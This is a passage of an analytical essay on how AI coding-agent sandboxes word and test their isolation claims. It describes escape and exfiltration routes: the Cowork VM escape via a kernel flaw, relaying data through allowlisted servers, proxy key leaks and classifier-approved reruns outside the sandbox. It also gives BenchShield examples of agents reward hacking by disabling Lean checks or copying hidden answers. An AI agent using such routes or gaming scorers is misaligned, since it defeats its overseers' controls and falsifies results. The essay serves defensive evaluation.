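Still, Cloudflare had some reason for assuming that network timings would be too noisy. A cached read and an uncached one differ by a few nanoseconds, while the researchers' remote timings varied by half a millisecond or more. Detecting a difference by averaging out random noise takes roughly (noise ÷ difference)² measurements. If the noise is 500,000 nanoseconds and the difference is 5 nanoseconds, that is ten billion measurements for one bit. But if an attacker can repeat the effect until the total difference is as large as the noise, a handful of measurements is enough. Mcilroy and colleagues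 had already described a general way to amplify a timing difference so that a clock of any resolution could detect it.

Cloudflare has since improved the detector, removed many of the pointers the attack relied on, and in September 2025 added processor-enforced memory protection between customers in the same process. Schwarzl and Pedersen found no sign of real attacks over the previous three years, but caution that neither the pointer change nor the memory protection is a complete defence against Spectre. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* concludes that isolation needs hardware enforcement because the software defences were not enough.

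### Firecracker on shared processors

Two microVMs on one server may share a processor. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues, 2023) examines what this means for Firecracker. In one of its threat models, called user-to-user, a malicious customer runs code in one microVM and tries to learn about or interfere with another customer's program. This is a fair test of AWS's claims because, as the published version notes, AWS says its threat model includes attacks through the processor's internal design.

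Andronchik and Lokhmakov describe tests of Firecracker 1.0.0 and 1.4.0 and single out one result. A variant of Medusa, an attack on data left in the processor's internal buffers, leaked information between microVMs but not on the same kind of machine without them, so adding a virtual machine made isolation worse against this variant.

*Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024) reports another leak, in Firecracker 1.1.0. A processor's speed changes with its workload, and an observer can use the pattern to recognize which program is running. The leak reveals less than reading memory does, though a program's identity can be confidential. Firecracker's container and microVM layers did not prevent the leak, which is unsurprising because both run on the same processor.

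These results describe old versions on particular processors. Firecracker's developers have since changed its device code and fixed flaws in it, but those changes don't show whether the processor leaks remain. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's 2026 comparison doesn't show this either, because its threat model excludes such leaks. Whether the leaks affect a current server depends on its processor, host settings and microcode (updatable software inside the processor), so an operator would have to repeat the tests on that server.

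### Bugs at the edge of a proof

Assumptions about software can fail too. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed code and ran tests to look for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Distributed systems run on several computers and have to keep them consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

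The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most of the 16 bugs they found were where verified code met unverified code, for example in the layer that handles files and network messages, which didn't behave as the proofs assumed. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools. They then wrote a testing tool aimed at these parts, which could detect 13 of the bugs.

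The number of bugs is weak evidence about sandboxes, because these were three research systems whose proofs did not concern confining hostile code. Their locations are more relevant, because a verified sandbox also has places where its proof relies on an assumption or stops. The WaVe runtime depends on an accurate description of what each operating system call does, and AWS's Isolation Engine has operations that its proofs don't yet cover. Testing is therefore still useful for a verified sandbox, and a tester would sensibly start in these places, as would an attacker who had read the theorem.

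Anthropic reports a similar pattern in products that have no such proofs. The hypervisors, gVisor and system-call filters it uses have been dependable, but its own allowlist proxy failed when files went to an attacker's account. Developers usually write the code around a well-tested boundary themselves, and fewer people have tried to break that code than the boundary.

### The shared files in Claude Cowork

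The local version of Cowork shows how an architectural argument can depend on such surrounding code. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that the virtual machine contains the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". Anthropic's support page for Cowork also described the hypervisor as isolating the code from the host.

The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Accomplish AI found a different arrangement on Macs. According to the researcher Oren Yomtov, Cowork gave the virtual machine read and write access to the Mac's entire file system, but only the administrator account inside the virtual machine could see those files. A flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel let ordinary code gain that account's powers. The agent could then read and change any file that the Mac's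 logged-in user could, including stored credentials, without a permission prompt.

The hypervisor worked as intended. The guarantee failed because it depended on code inside the virtual machine never gaining administrator privileges there. People use virtual machines largely to avoid depending on that. Cowork's designers shared every file with the virtual machine and relied on the virtual machine's kernel to hide most of them, which put that kernel back into the trusted computing base. Anthropic had said that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work against an attacker with full control of the virtual machine.

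Accomplish AI estimated that the flaw affected about 500,000 Mac users. Anthropic closed Accomplish AI's report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. The latest version of Cowork runs tasks in the cloud by default. Anthropic says each cloud session gets its own temporary sandbox, which can't reach the user's network unless someone allows it. This default removes the local escape route for most users, but The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that people who choose to run Cowork locally are still exposed. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, calls the response a partial mitigation.

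Yomtov argues that fixing the kernel flaw isn't enough, because others like it appear regularly and leave users "structurally one bug behind". Accomplish AI recommends sharing only the folders that the user has connected, so that an attacker who took over the virtual machine would find none of the Mac's other files there. This is the better remedy because it protects those files without assuming that the kernel has no exploitable flaws. A kernel update makes that assumption true only until somebody finds the next flaw.

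A separate dispute about Cowork on Windows concerned the threat model. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes an attack that the security company Armadin reported in March. Anthropic declined to treat it as a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. That exclusion is reasonable for a sandbox meant to protect the host from code inside it, but it wouldn't cover the Mac finding, where the attack began inside the virtual machine.

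### What a located fault is worth

Proponents of proofs and scoped arguments reply that cases like these support their view. If assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together imply a property, and the property fails, at least one assumption must be false. Engineers can check each assumption, then review other guarantees that rely on the false one. In Cowork's case they could point to one sentence, "nothing else on the host is visible", and change the software until it was true. If a vendor says only that a product is "secure", an escape shows that the claim is false but not which part of the reasoning was wrong, because the vendor gave none.

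If the list of assumptions is complete, the chance that the property fails is at most the sum of the chances that each assumption fails, even if the failures are related. With ten assumptions, each 99% likely to hold, the property has at least a 90% chance of holding. Nobody has exact figures for a real sandbox, but the bound suggests starting with the assumption most likely to fail. If one assumption has a 20% chance of failing, even a perfect proof won't lower that chance.

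This reply has a serious weakness, because both arguments depend on the list being complete. McIlroy and colleagues note that top experts overlooked the flaws behind Spectre for decades. Before 2018, a typical proof about a programming language didn't list the premise that discarded computations leave no trace. Users therefore couldn't have learned of the risk from the list, although proponents could locate the fault afterwards.

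The reply is still a good reason to prefer scoped claims, which are easier to repair and to question, but it doesn't justify acting as if the assumptions were true. Knowing which assumption was false does little to help a user whose key has leaked, so someone has to check the assumptions before anyone relies on the guarantee.

### What would settle a particular case

The most direct evidence about leaks through the processor would be a proof whose model includes speculative execution and timing. Mcilroy and colleagues built a model with speculative execution and proved that one defence against one variant of Spectre is correct in that model. They warned that extending such a model to real hardware makes effective and efficient protection look very difficult. A proof for a real product would need a reliable description of everything a processor may reveal through timing, and tests of whether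 actual processors match it.

A tester can look for mismatches by running the same program many times with the secret set to 0 and to 1, and comparing the times recorded by an observer in another sandbox. A clear difference refutes the claim for that machine. Finding no difference is weaker evidence and needs a positive control, such as a deliberately leaky program whose leak the observer can detect. The tester should also report the smallest difference the test could detect, since an attacker may be able to amplify a smaller one.

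Testers have to check assumptions about configuration on the product as installed. In Cowork's case, a tester could have put a marker file on the Mac outside the shared folders and looked for it from inside the virtual machine. The result would have depended on the account they used. With an ordinary account, they would not have found the file, and the test would have passed. If the claim is that the boundary survives an attacker who controls the virtual machine, the tester should start with the administrator account. They don't need a kernel flaw to do this, because they can set up a copy of the virtual machine in which they already have administrator access.

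If a design depends on a kernel having no known flaws, the vendor should measure how long fixes take to reach users. The delay that matters runs from the day a flaw or its fix becomes public to the day the corrected version is running, so the date when a vendor publishes an update isn't enough. Suppose relevant flaws become public at random, r times a year on average, and each stays open on users' machines for d days. At any given moment, the chance that at least one is open is

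1 − e^(−rd/365).

With six flaws a year and a delay of 30 days, users are exposed about 39% of the time. Cutting the delay to three days reduces this to about 5%. The formula leaves out flaws that an attacker knows about before anyone publishes them. Faster updates can't help with those, but keeping the host's other files out of the virtual machine can.

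## How agent tools word their sandbox claims

Anthropic's statement about Cowork, "nothing else on the host is visible", was specific enough for outsiders to disprove. Most developers never test such statements. They infer from the vendor's documentation what the sandbox will prevent, and arrange their work accordingly. A misleading phrase can therefore leave files exposed even when the software works as designed.

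Six products show the range of wording. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI run an agent's commands on the developer's own computer. Docker Sandboxes also runs there but puts the agent in a microVM. Cloudflare's Sandbox SDK lets a company's application run code in virtual machines on Cloudflare's servers. The claims come from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Docker's documentation, Cursor's *Run Modes*, Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* and Cloudflare's *Security model*.

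Such pages go out of date quickly. According to Cursor's *Agent Security* on 10 May 2026, terminal commands needed the user's approval by default. On 29 May, Cursor released a new recommended default that runs many commands without approval. The table therefore gives a date for each page. "Implied" means the reader has to infer the entry.

| Tool and date | Wording | Property | Adversary | Main assumptions |
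|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 21 October 2026 | "not a complete isolation boundary" | Shell commands can write and connect only where the settings allow | A compromised agent | The sandbox is on and able to start, and every allowed domain is trustworthy |
| Codex, 7 June 2026 | "network access turned off" | Commands write only in the workspace and have no network | Prompt injection | Nobody turns the network on without also turning on the filter |
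| Cursor, 24 November 2026 | Commands cannot "contact arbitrary network destinations" | Limits on writing, protected files and destinations | Prompt injection and the model's own mistakes | The built-in domains are harmless (implied) |
| Gemini CLI, 14 August 2026 | "Limit file system access to project directory" | Varies with the chosen profile | "Untrusted code", with no further detail | Not stated |
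| Docker Sandboxes, undated | Credentials "aren't stored inside the sandbox" | Secrets stay on the host | Code in the sandbox (implied) | The proxy sends secrets only to approved services (implied) |
| Cloudflare Sandbox SDK, 28 August 2026 | "complete isolation" | Separate files, processes and network stacks, with resource limits | Code in another sandbox (implied) | Each user has a separate sandbox, and the customer checks who is asking |

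The comparison also covers what a user gets by default, how the vendor supports the claim, and what researchers have found.

| Tool | Default setting | Evidence offered | Published finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sandbox off; once on, commands can read almost the whole computer | Commands for checking that the sandbox is on; open-source engine | The engine did not properly enforce an empty allowlist (2025) |
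| Codex | Sandbox on, network off, reads almost anywhere | A command for trying out the sandbox; published tests | A command trusted by name could do harm (fixed, 2026) |
| Cursor | Shell commands sandboxed when possible; reads anywhere; almost 100 domains open | Link to an engineering article | Programs outside the sandbox ran files the agent had written (fixed, 2026) |
| Gemini CLI | Sandbox optional; on a Mac, broad reads and open network | Commands for inspecting the sandbox | Prompt injection led to code execution (fixed, July 2025) |
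| Docker Sandboxes | Cursor's agent runs without approval prompts | A walkthrough with simulated terminals | Secrets could go to unapproved destinations (fixed, November 2026) |
| Cloudflare Sandbox SDK | A separate virtual machine for each sandbox | Link to a description of the platform | — |

Most of this evidence helps users inspect their own installation, and none of it comes from an outside attack on the product. The dash for Cloudflare isn't evidence of security, for the same reason that libkrun's lack of published vulnerabilities wasn't.

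### Limits on writing presented as protection of data

The claim that project files stay confidential depends on what sandboxed code can read and where it can send that data. Limits on writing to files protect their integrity, but vendors sometimes describe these limits in words that suggest confidentiality.

Google lists limiting file access to the project directory as a benefit of its sandbox, but the default profile on a Mac limits only writes. It allows broad file reads and open network access, so a sandboxed command can read the developer's password files and send them anywhere without bypassing any control. Of the six profiles Google offers, only "strict-proxied" both restricts reads and sends network traffic through a proxy. Google describes the default profile accurately further down the same page, but a developer who reads only the list of benefits will wrongly believe that the default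 profile limits reads to the project directory.

Anthropic's 2025 launch post for the Claude Code sandbox has a similar problem. Anthropic wrote that file isolation ensures Claude "can only access or modify specific directories", but the post's description of what commands can do rules out only changes to files outside those directories. According to the October 2026 documentation, sandboxed commands can by default read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. Anthropic adds that this includes credential files, and that Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect.

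At least one comparison by security specialists repeated the broad version. In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, which compares coding agents for Pillar Security, Cohen and Fogel (2026) listed Claude Code as able to read only the current working directory. That entry was wrong unless Anthropic widened the default after the article was published in February. Yet the same article advises buyers to ask whether a sandbox restricts reading or only writing.

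Their table also lists Claude Code's known vulnerabilities as "None reported". GitHub had already published the 2025 advisory about empty allowlists in sandbox-runtime, the package Anthropic uses to build the Claude Code sandbox. A buyer who searches only for a product's name can miss flaws it inherits from the packages it is built on.

Cohen and Fogel cite a November 2025 report that Cursor's full read access had exposed credentials. Cursor added a stricter mode on 1 October 2026, in version 3.23. In that mode, the agent asks before reading outside the project, and sandboxed commands on macOS and Linux can read only the project, paths the user has listed, and the system files that common tools need. Cursor kept the permissive mode as the default, so users who don't change the setting still get broad read access.

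OpenAI's wording is better. In a post about building a Windows sandbox for Codex, OpenAI says the default mode lets Codex "read files almost anywhere" but write only in the workspace, with no internet access unless the user asks for it. From that sentence, a developer can tell that only the network limit keeps a secret Codex can read from leaving the laptop.

Users can also stop Codex from reading particular files. OpenAI's *Permissions*, documentation dated 3 June 2026 for a feature then in beta, gives the example of a rule against reading any file whose name ends in ".env", where developers often keep passwords. On Linux and Windows, Codex may need to find the matching files before the sandbox starts, and it searches only to a depth that the user sets. The rule might not cover a password file that is deeper than that or appears later. OpenAI documents the depth limit, but a developer who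 wants to rely on the rule can test it by putting a marker file at the deepest level and trying to read it.

### Settings that differ from the stated default

Cursor describes network access as "Blocked by default, then opened by your network mode". But the default network mode opens it to a built-in list of almost 100 domains, many of them for downloading packages. The list includes GitHub and GitLab, where anyone can open an account. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data leave. Under Cursor's defaults, the claim "code in this sandbox cannot send the project's files to the internet" is false on any ordinary reading. Cursor also has a mode that permits only domains the user lists, and "blocked by default" describes that mode much better.

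Google makes the same kind of mistake about files when it writes that "by default, the sandbox only has access to the current project workspace". That describes the container method, in which the container receives the project folder and little else from the host, but not the default profile on a Mac.

Claude Code's documentation is more accurate, but it shows how much work a default can leave to the user. To make the claim about project files true for shell commands, a developer would have to do all of the following:

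1. Turn the sandbox on.
2. Tell Claude Code to exit if the sandbox can't start. Otherwise a missing software package means that commands run with no sandbox.
3. Forbid retries outside the sandbox. By default Claude may rerun a blocked command without it. The user normally has to approve this, but in the mode that skips permission checks, nobody does.
4. Refuse unlisted domains outright, so that nobody can approve one in a hurry.
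5. Leave no command on the list of exceptions that run outside the sandbox.

Even then, the agent's built-in tools and helper programs remain outside the sandbox. To cover those, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code program inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime. In a guide to these options dated 19 November 2026, Anthropic notes that isolation doesn't change what is sent to the model, so the files Claude reads still go to Anthropic or another provider. The claim "This agent cannot send the project's files to the internet" is therefore false for any agent that uses a remote model, although "Sandboxed commands cannot send them" may still be true.

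If a user turns on network access in Codex but lists no allowed domains, the result depends on the filtering proxy. Codex permits no external destinations if the proxy is on, but commands can connect to anything if it is off. OpenAI documents both combinations explicitly. A developer could still describe either one in a report as "network access enabled, no domains allowed", and a reader would need a test or the proxy setting to tell which was meant.

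### "Isolated" without a named asset

A claim that code is "isolated" is incomplete unless it says what the code is isolated from. Google describes the container option in Gemini CLI as "complete process isolation", although containers share the host's kernel. Google also calls gVisor the strongest isolation available in Gemini CLI, which implies that ordinary containers don't provide complete isolation. Gemini CLI uses gVisor only if the user selects it.

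Some people run Gemini CLI inside a Docker container and want it to start sandboxes from there. Google tells them to share the host's Docker control socket with the outer container, and includes no warning with the instruction. Anthropic warns that access to this socket effectively gives access to the host. A user who followed Google's instructions could reasonably think they had two layers of protection, but anyone in control of the outer container could use the socket to start new containers on the host with whatever access they liked.

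Cloudflare also promises "complete isolation", but specifies what that means. Sandboxes can't reach each other's files or processes, they have separate network stacks, and each has limits on processor time, memory and disk. A customer can test these four properties. Cloudflare also lists what customers must provide themselves, such as authentication, and warns that sandbox identifiers aren't cryptographically secure.

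Cloudflare and Anthropic use "network isolation" to mean different things. Cloudflare means separate network stacks, which keep one sandbox's traffic apart from another's. Anthropic means limits on which domains a command can contact. A sandbox with its own network stack can still have unrestricted internet access, so the developer with the project files needs domain limits.

Cloudflare lists container escapes among the threats the SDK protects against, a claim based on the design, which it describes as "VM-based isolation". It would be more accurate to say that an attacker who escapes the container is still inside a virtual machine. Leaks through shared processors are on neither this list nor the list of customer responsibilities. Given what researchers found in Cloudflare's Workers service, a customer with valuable secrets should ask which list these leaks belong on.

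### The Vercel and Docker leaks

Two flaws from late 2026 show how secrets can leak while a carefully worded claim stays true.

Vercel Sandbox is a service for running code in isolated environments, and its users can restrict a sandbox to approved destinations. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that researchers at the security startup AIR showed a way to get data to other destinations. A specially made digital certificate, sent to an approved server, could make that server contact an attacker's server and pass data to it. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said the sandbox never communicated directly with the attacker's server.

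On this account, "code in the sandbox can connect only to approved servers" could have been true throughout the attack, but "data from the sandbox can reach only approved servers" was false because the approved server acted as a confused deputy. The headline calls this a path to escape, but the code apparently gained no access to anything outside its boundary. It did get data out, which is just as bad for someone protecting project files.

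The evidence so far comes from AIR. Hoffman said Vercel told AIR that it needed time to work out a fix. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack but couldn't rule it out.

If approved servers can relay data, a long allowlist becomes riskier in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose each approved domain independently has a 1% chance of offering such a relay. With one domain on the list, the chance of at least one relay is 1%. With 100 domains, about as many as Cursor's built-in list, it is

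1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Each domain added to an allowlist adds another server whose behaviour the sandbox claim depends on, so a longer list makes the claim more likely to fail. The size of that increase is unknown, because nobody has measured the real failure rate and the domains on a list aren't independent.

Docker Sandboxes keeps the keys to outside services on the host, where a proxy adds them to the agent's requests. NVIDIA recommends this arrangement, and Docker accurately states that credentials "aren't stored inside the sandbox". However, PCQuest reports that Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found a weakness in how the proxy restricted keys to approved destinations. If the supplier of a third-party agent kit changed the kit, or somebody compromised it, the proxy could send keys to an unapproved destination without asking the developer again.

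The weakness affected versions from 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. Thirteen service integrations shared the faulty code, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Kennedy demonstrated the leak with a test key for Anthropic's service. PCQuest reports no confirmation of widespread exploitation.

Docker's sentence about storage stayed true, because the keys were never stored in the sandbox. But readers would naturally take it to mean that the sandboxed agent couldn't cause a leak, which was false. The microVM did not contribute to the failure. Cohen and Fogel had argued in February that a microVM with cloud credentials inside it is hardly more secure than a container with the same credentials. Docker had kept the credentials outside, so preventing a leak depended on the proxy's check of where it sent them.

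Claude Code has a comparable feature, and its documentation addresses more of these issues. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real key on requests to chosen hosts. Anthropic warns that if the user names no hosts for a key, the proxy will supply it to every allowed domain. Claude Code accepts this configuration only from the user's own settings, an administrator's settings or the command line, and ignores any in the project's files. That rule should prevent changes to a project's files from redirecting a key, which is close to what went wrong at Docker. Anthropic offers no test results for this rule.

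### Disclaimers that identify a weakness

A disclaimer is useful when it identifies an attack the control may not stop. OpenAI's note on name lookups does this well. Before Codex permits a connection to a named site, it checks that the name doesn't point to a private address, such as another machine on the office network. An attacker who controls the name can change where it points after the check, an attack known as DNS rebinding. OpenAI writes that its check reduces this risk but "does not eliminate it", explains what a complete fix would require, and advises anyone who faces hostile name servers to add controls at a lower level.

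Anthropic is similarly specific about its proxy, which by default allows or blocks connections based on the site name the command supplies and doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic. Code in the sandbox could therefore claim to contact an allowed site while reaching another on the same infrastructure. Anthropic also states that the shell sandbox alone is "not sufficient for fully unattended runs", because it doesn't cover the agent's other tools.

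Cursor openly states the limits of features that people might mistake for security boundaries. In May 2026 it called its list of commands that run without approval "not a security guarantee" and acknowledged that bypasses were possible. The 14 July 2026 edition of Cursor's *Run Modes* has a section headed "Auto-review is not a security boundary". In Auto-review, Cursor's recommended default, a small language model called a classifier judges commands that can't use the sandbox. Cursor warns that Auto-review may allow a call the user would have blocked.

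According to the November documentation, when a command fails because of a sandbox restriction, the agent can rerun it outside the sandbox after the classifier has reviewed it. The classifier therefore controls what leaves the sandbox, although Cursor has said that it is not a security boundary. On the same page, Cursor writes that it asks for the user's approval when a command runs outside the sandbox. It is hard to see how both statements can hold in Auto-review mode, where the classifier is meant to decide without asking. A team that depends on human approval should first test with a harmless command whether Cursor asks for it.

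Google's main disclaimer is that sandboxing "reduces but doesn't eliminate all risks". This is true of every sandbox. Herley's argument implies that no observation could refute it, and it doesn't help a developer decide what to do. Anthropic's "Not a complete isolation boundary" would be just as uninformative on its own, but Anthropic follows it with a list of specific limitations.

### What a certificate covers

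Vendors can also overstate good evidence, as Edera did when it described its results for 18 known scenarios as "zero escapes". Government buyers dealt with a similar problem long before coding agents existed. They rely on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, which separates what a product claims from how carefully evaluators checked those claims.

The claim goes into a document called the security target, which describes the exact product and configuration under evaluation, the threats the product should resist, assumptions about its surroundings, and the security functions it must provide. This covers the property, adversary and assumptions in a checkable security claim. An independent laboratory then evaluates the product against the document.

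The thoroughness of the check is often given as an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1, which involves basic functional testing, to EAL7, which requires formal methods in the design and extensive testing. A higher level means stronger evidence that the product meets its security target, though the target itself may be no more ambitious.

Suppose two companies sell sandboxes for coding agents. The first has an EAL6 certificate for a security target that covers only the claim that commands can't write outside the project. The second has an EAL2 certificate for a target that also covers blocking connections to unlisted sites, even if a hostile package controls the commands. The first company can advertise the higher number, but only the second company's certificate is evidence, at least modest evidence, about whether project files can reach the internet.

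People misread the levels because comparing single numbers is easier than reading a long security target. Buyers can misread "formally verified" in the same way.

### A tool that limits its claims to its records

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool whose verdicts distinguish between these things. The tool checks whether a particular run of an AI agent benchmark stayed within the rules. In these benchmarks, an agent works on a task and a program scores the result. Some agents get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

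In one example, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a proof assistant. The scoring program ran in its own isolated environment and rebuilt the project from scratch, but the agent's submission included a setting that turned off part of Lean's checking, so a false proof received full marks. In another example, the agent found the hidden answers on a public website and copied them into the required format. Both scores were invalid even though the scorer's isolation held.

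BenchShield starts from a finite model of the events that can affect a score, such as the agent handing in its work or the scorer reading a file. It checks the setup for open paths before the agent runs, then records events from outside the agent's environment during the run. It reports one of four verdicts:

- "Checked" means that the recorded events are consistent with the rules in the model.
- "VectorExposed" means that the task left a way to cheat open, without evidence that this agent used it.
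- "AgentViolation" means that the records show the agent using one.
- "Inconclusive" means that the records aren't enough to decide.

The last verdict would describe a broken SandboxEval test better than "Denied" does. The distinction between an open path and its use also matters for sandboxes, because Pillar's demonstrations showed only that certain paths were open.

Zheng and colleagues also state their threat model, in which the adversary is the agent and any code it runs. The trusted computing base includes the host and BenchShield's own components, and they trust the operating system and container software to enforce the controls they report. An agent that escaped its container could therefore make a "Checked" verdict unreliable. They limit every claim to the model, the task description and the available evidence, and don't claim to show that the scoring program measures what its designers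 wanted.

To test BenchShield, people labelled 456 runs drawn from more than 31,000 public ones. BenchShield used its outside records to detect reward hacking with 96% accuracy, compared with 36% for a detector that had only the agent's transcript. It never labelled an attempted exploit as clean. Reward hacking occurred in 69% of the labelled runs, but this rate doesn't apply to agents in general because the set includes cheating that researchers deliberately provoked.

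The researchers also examined six standard isolation mechanisms one at a time. Running the scorer in a separate environment removed most of the exposure in four of the seven categories they track. None of the six mechanisms helped when a broken check let a run through or when the scoring rule was too weak. Claude Code has the first problem by default, because it runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start.

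### The example claim, rewritten

"Code in this sandbox cannot send the project's files to the internet" can now become two better statements. Suppose the developer's tool works like Claude Code, and the allowlist contains one site, a package registry. The developer has made all five changes to the settings and repeated the earlier network test with a marker file. With illustrative figures, the test result would read:

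> On 2 December 2026 we tested one version of the tool on one laptop, with the attached settings and one domain on the allowlist. Sandboxed commands tried to deliver a marker file to a server not on the allowlist, five times by each of six listed routes. None of the 30 copies arrived, but all 30 did when we repeated the attempts with the network limit off. When we removed a package that the sandbox needs, the tool would not start. We did not test whether the allowed domain can pass data on.

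Anyone with the settings file can repeat this. The missing-package check is there because the other results would be irrelevant if the sandbox silently failed to start. The final sentence is there because of the Vercel finding.

A threat-model claim has to cover attempts that nobody has made yet, so it needs an adversary and assumptions:

> Shell commands in this sandbox cannot open a network connection to any server except the package registry, even if a malicious package or a prompt injection controls them. We assume the kernel, the sandboxing tool and the proxy have no flaw the attacker can exploit, the attached settings are in force, and the registry does not pass data on. The claim does not cover the agent's own web and file tools, data the agent sends to its model, programs outside the sandbox that later run project files, or covert channels. Our evidence is the test of 2 December and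 a review of the code that compares requests with the allowlist.

One connection to another server would refute the claim if these assumptions held. If files leaked through the registry instead, the claim would still stand, but the developer would know which assumption had failed and could remove the registry from the list or put a more restrictive service in front of it.

No vendor will print that paragraph on a product's front page, but a short claim can still be accurate. For a tool with these settings, a vendor could write: "Sandboxed commands can connect only to sites you list. They can read most files on your computer, and they could send those files to any site on the list."
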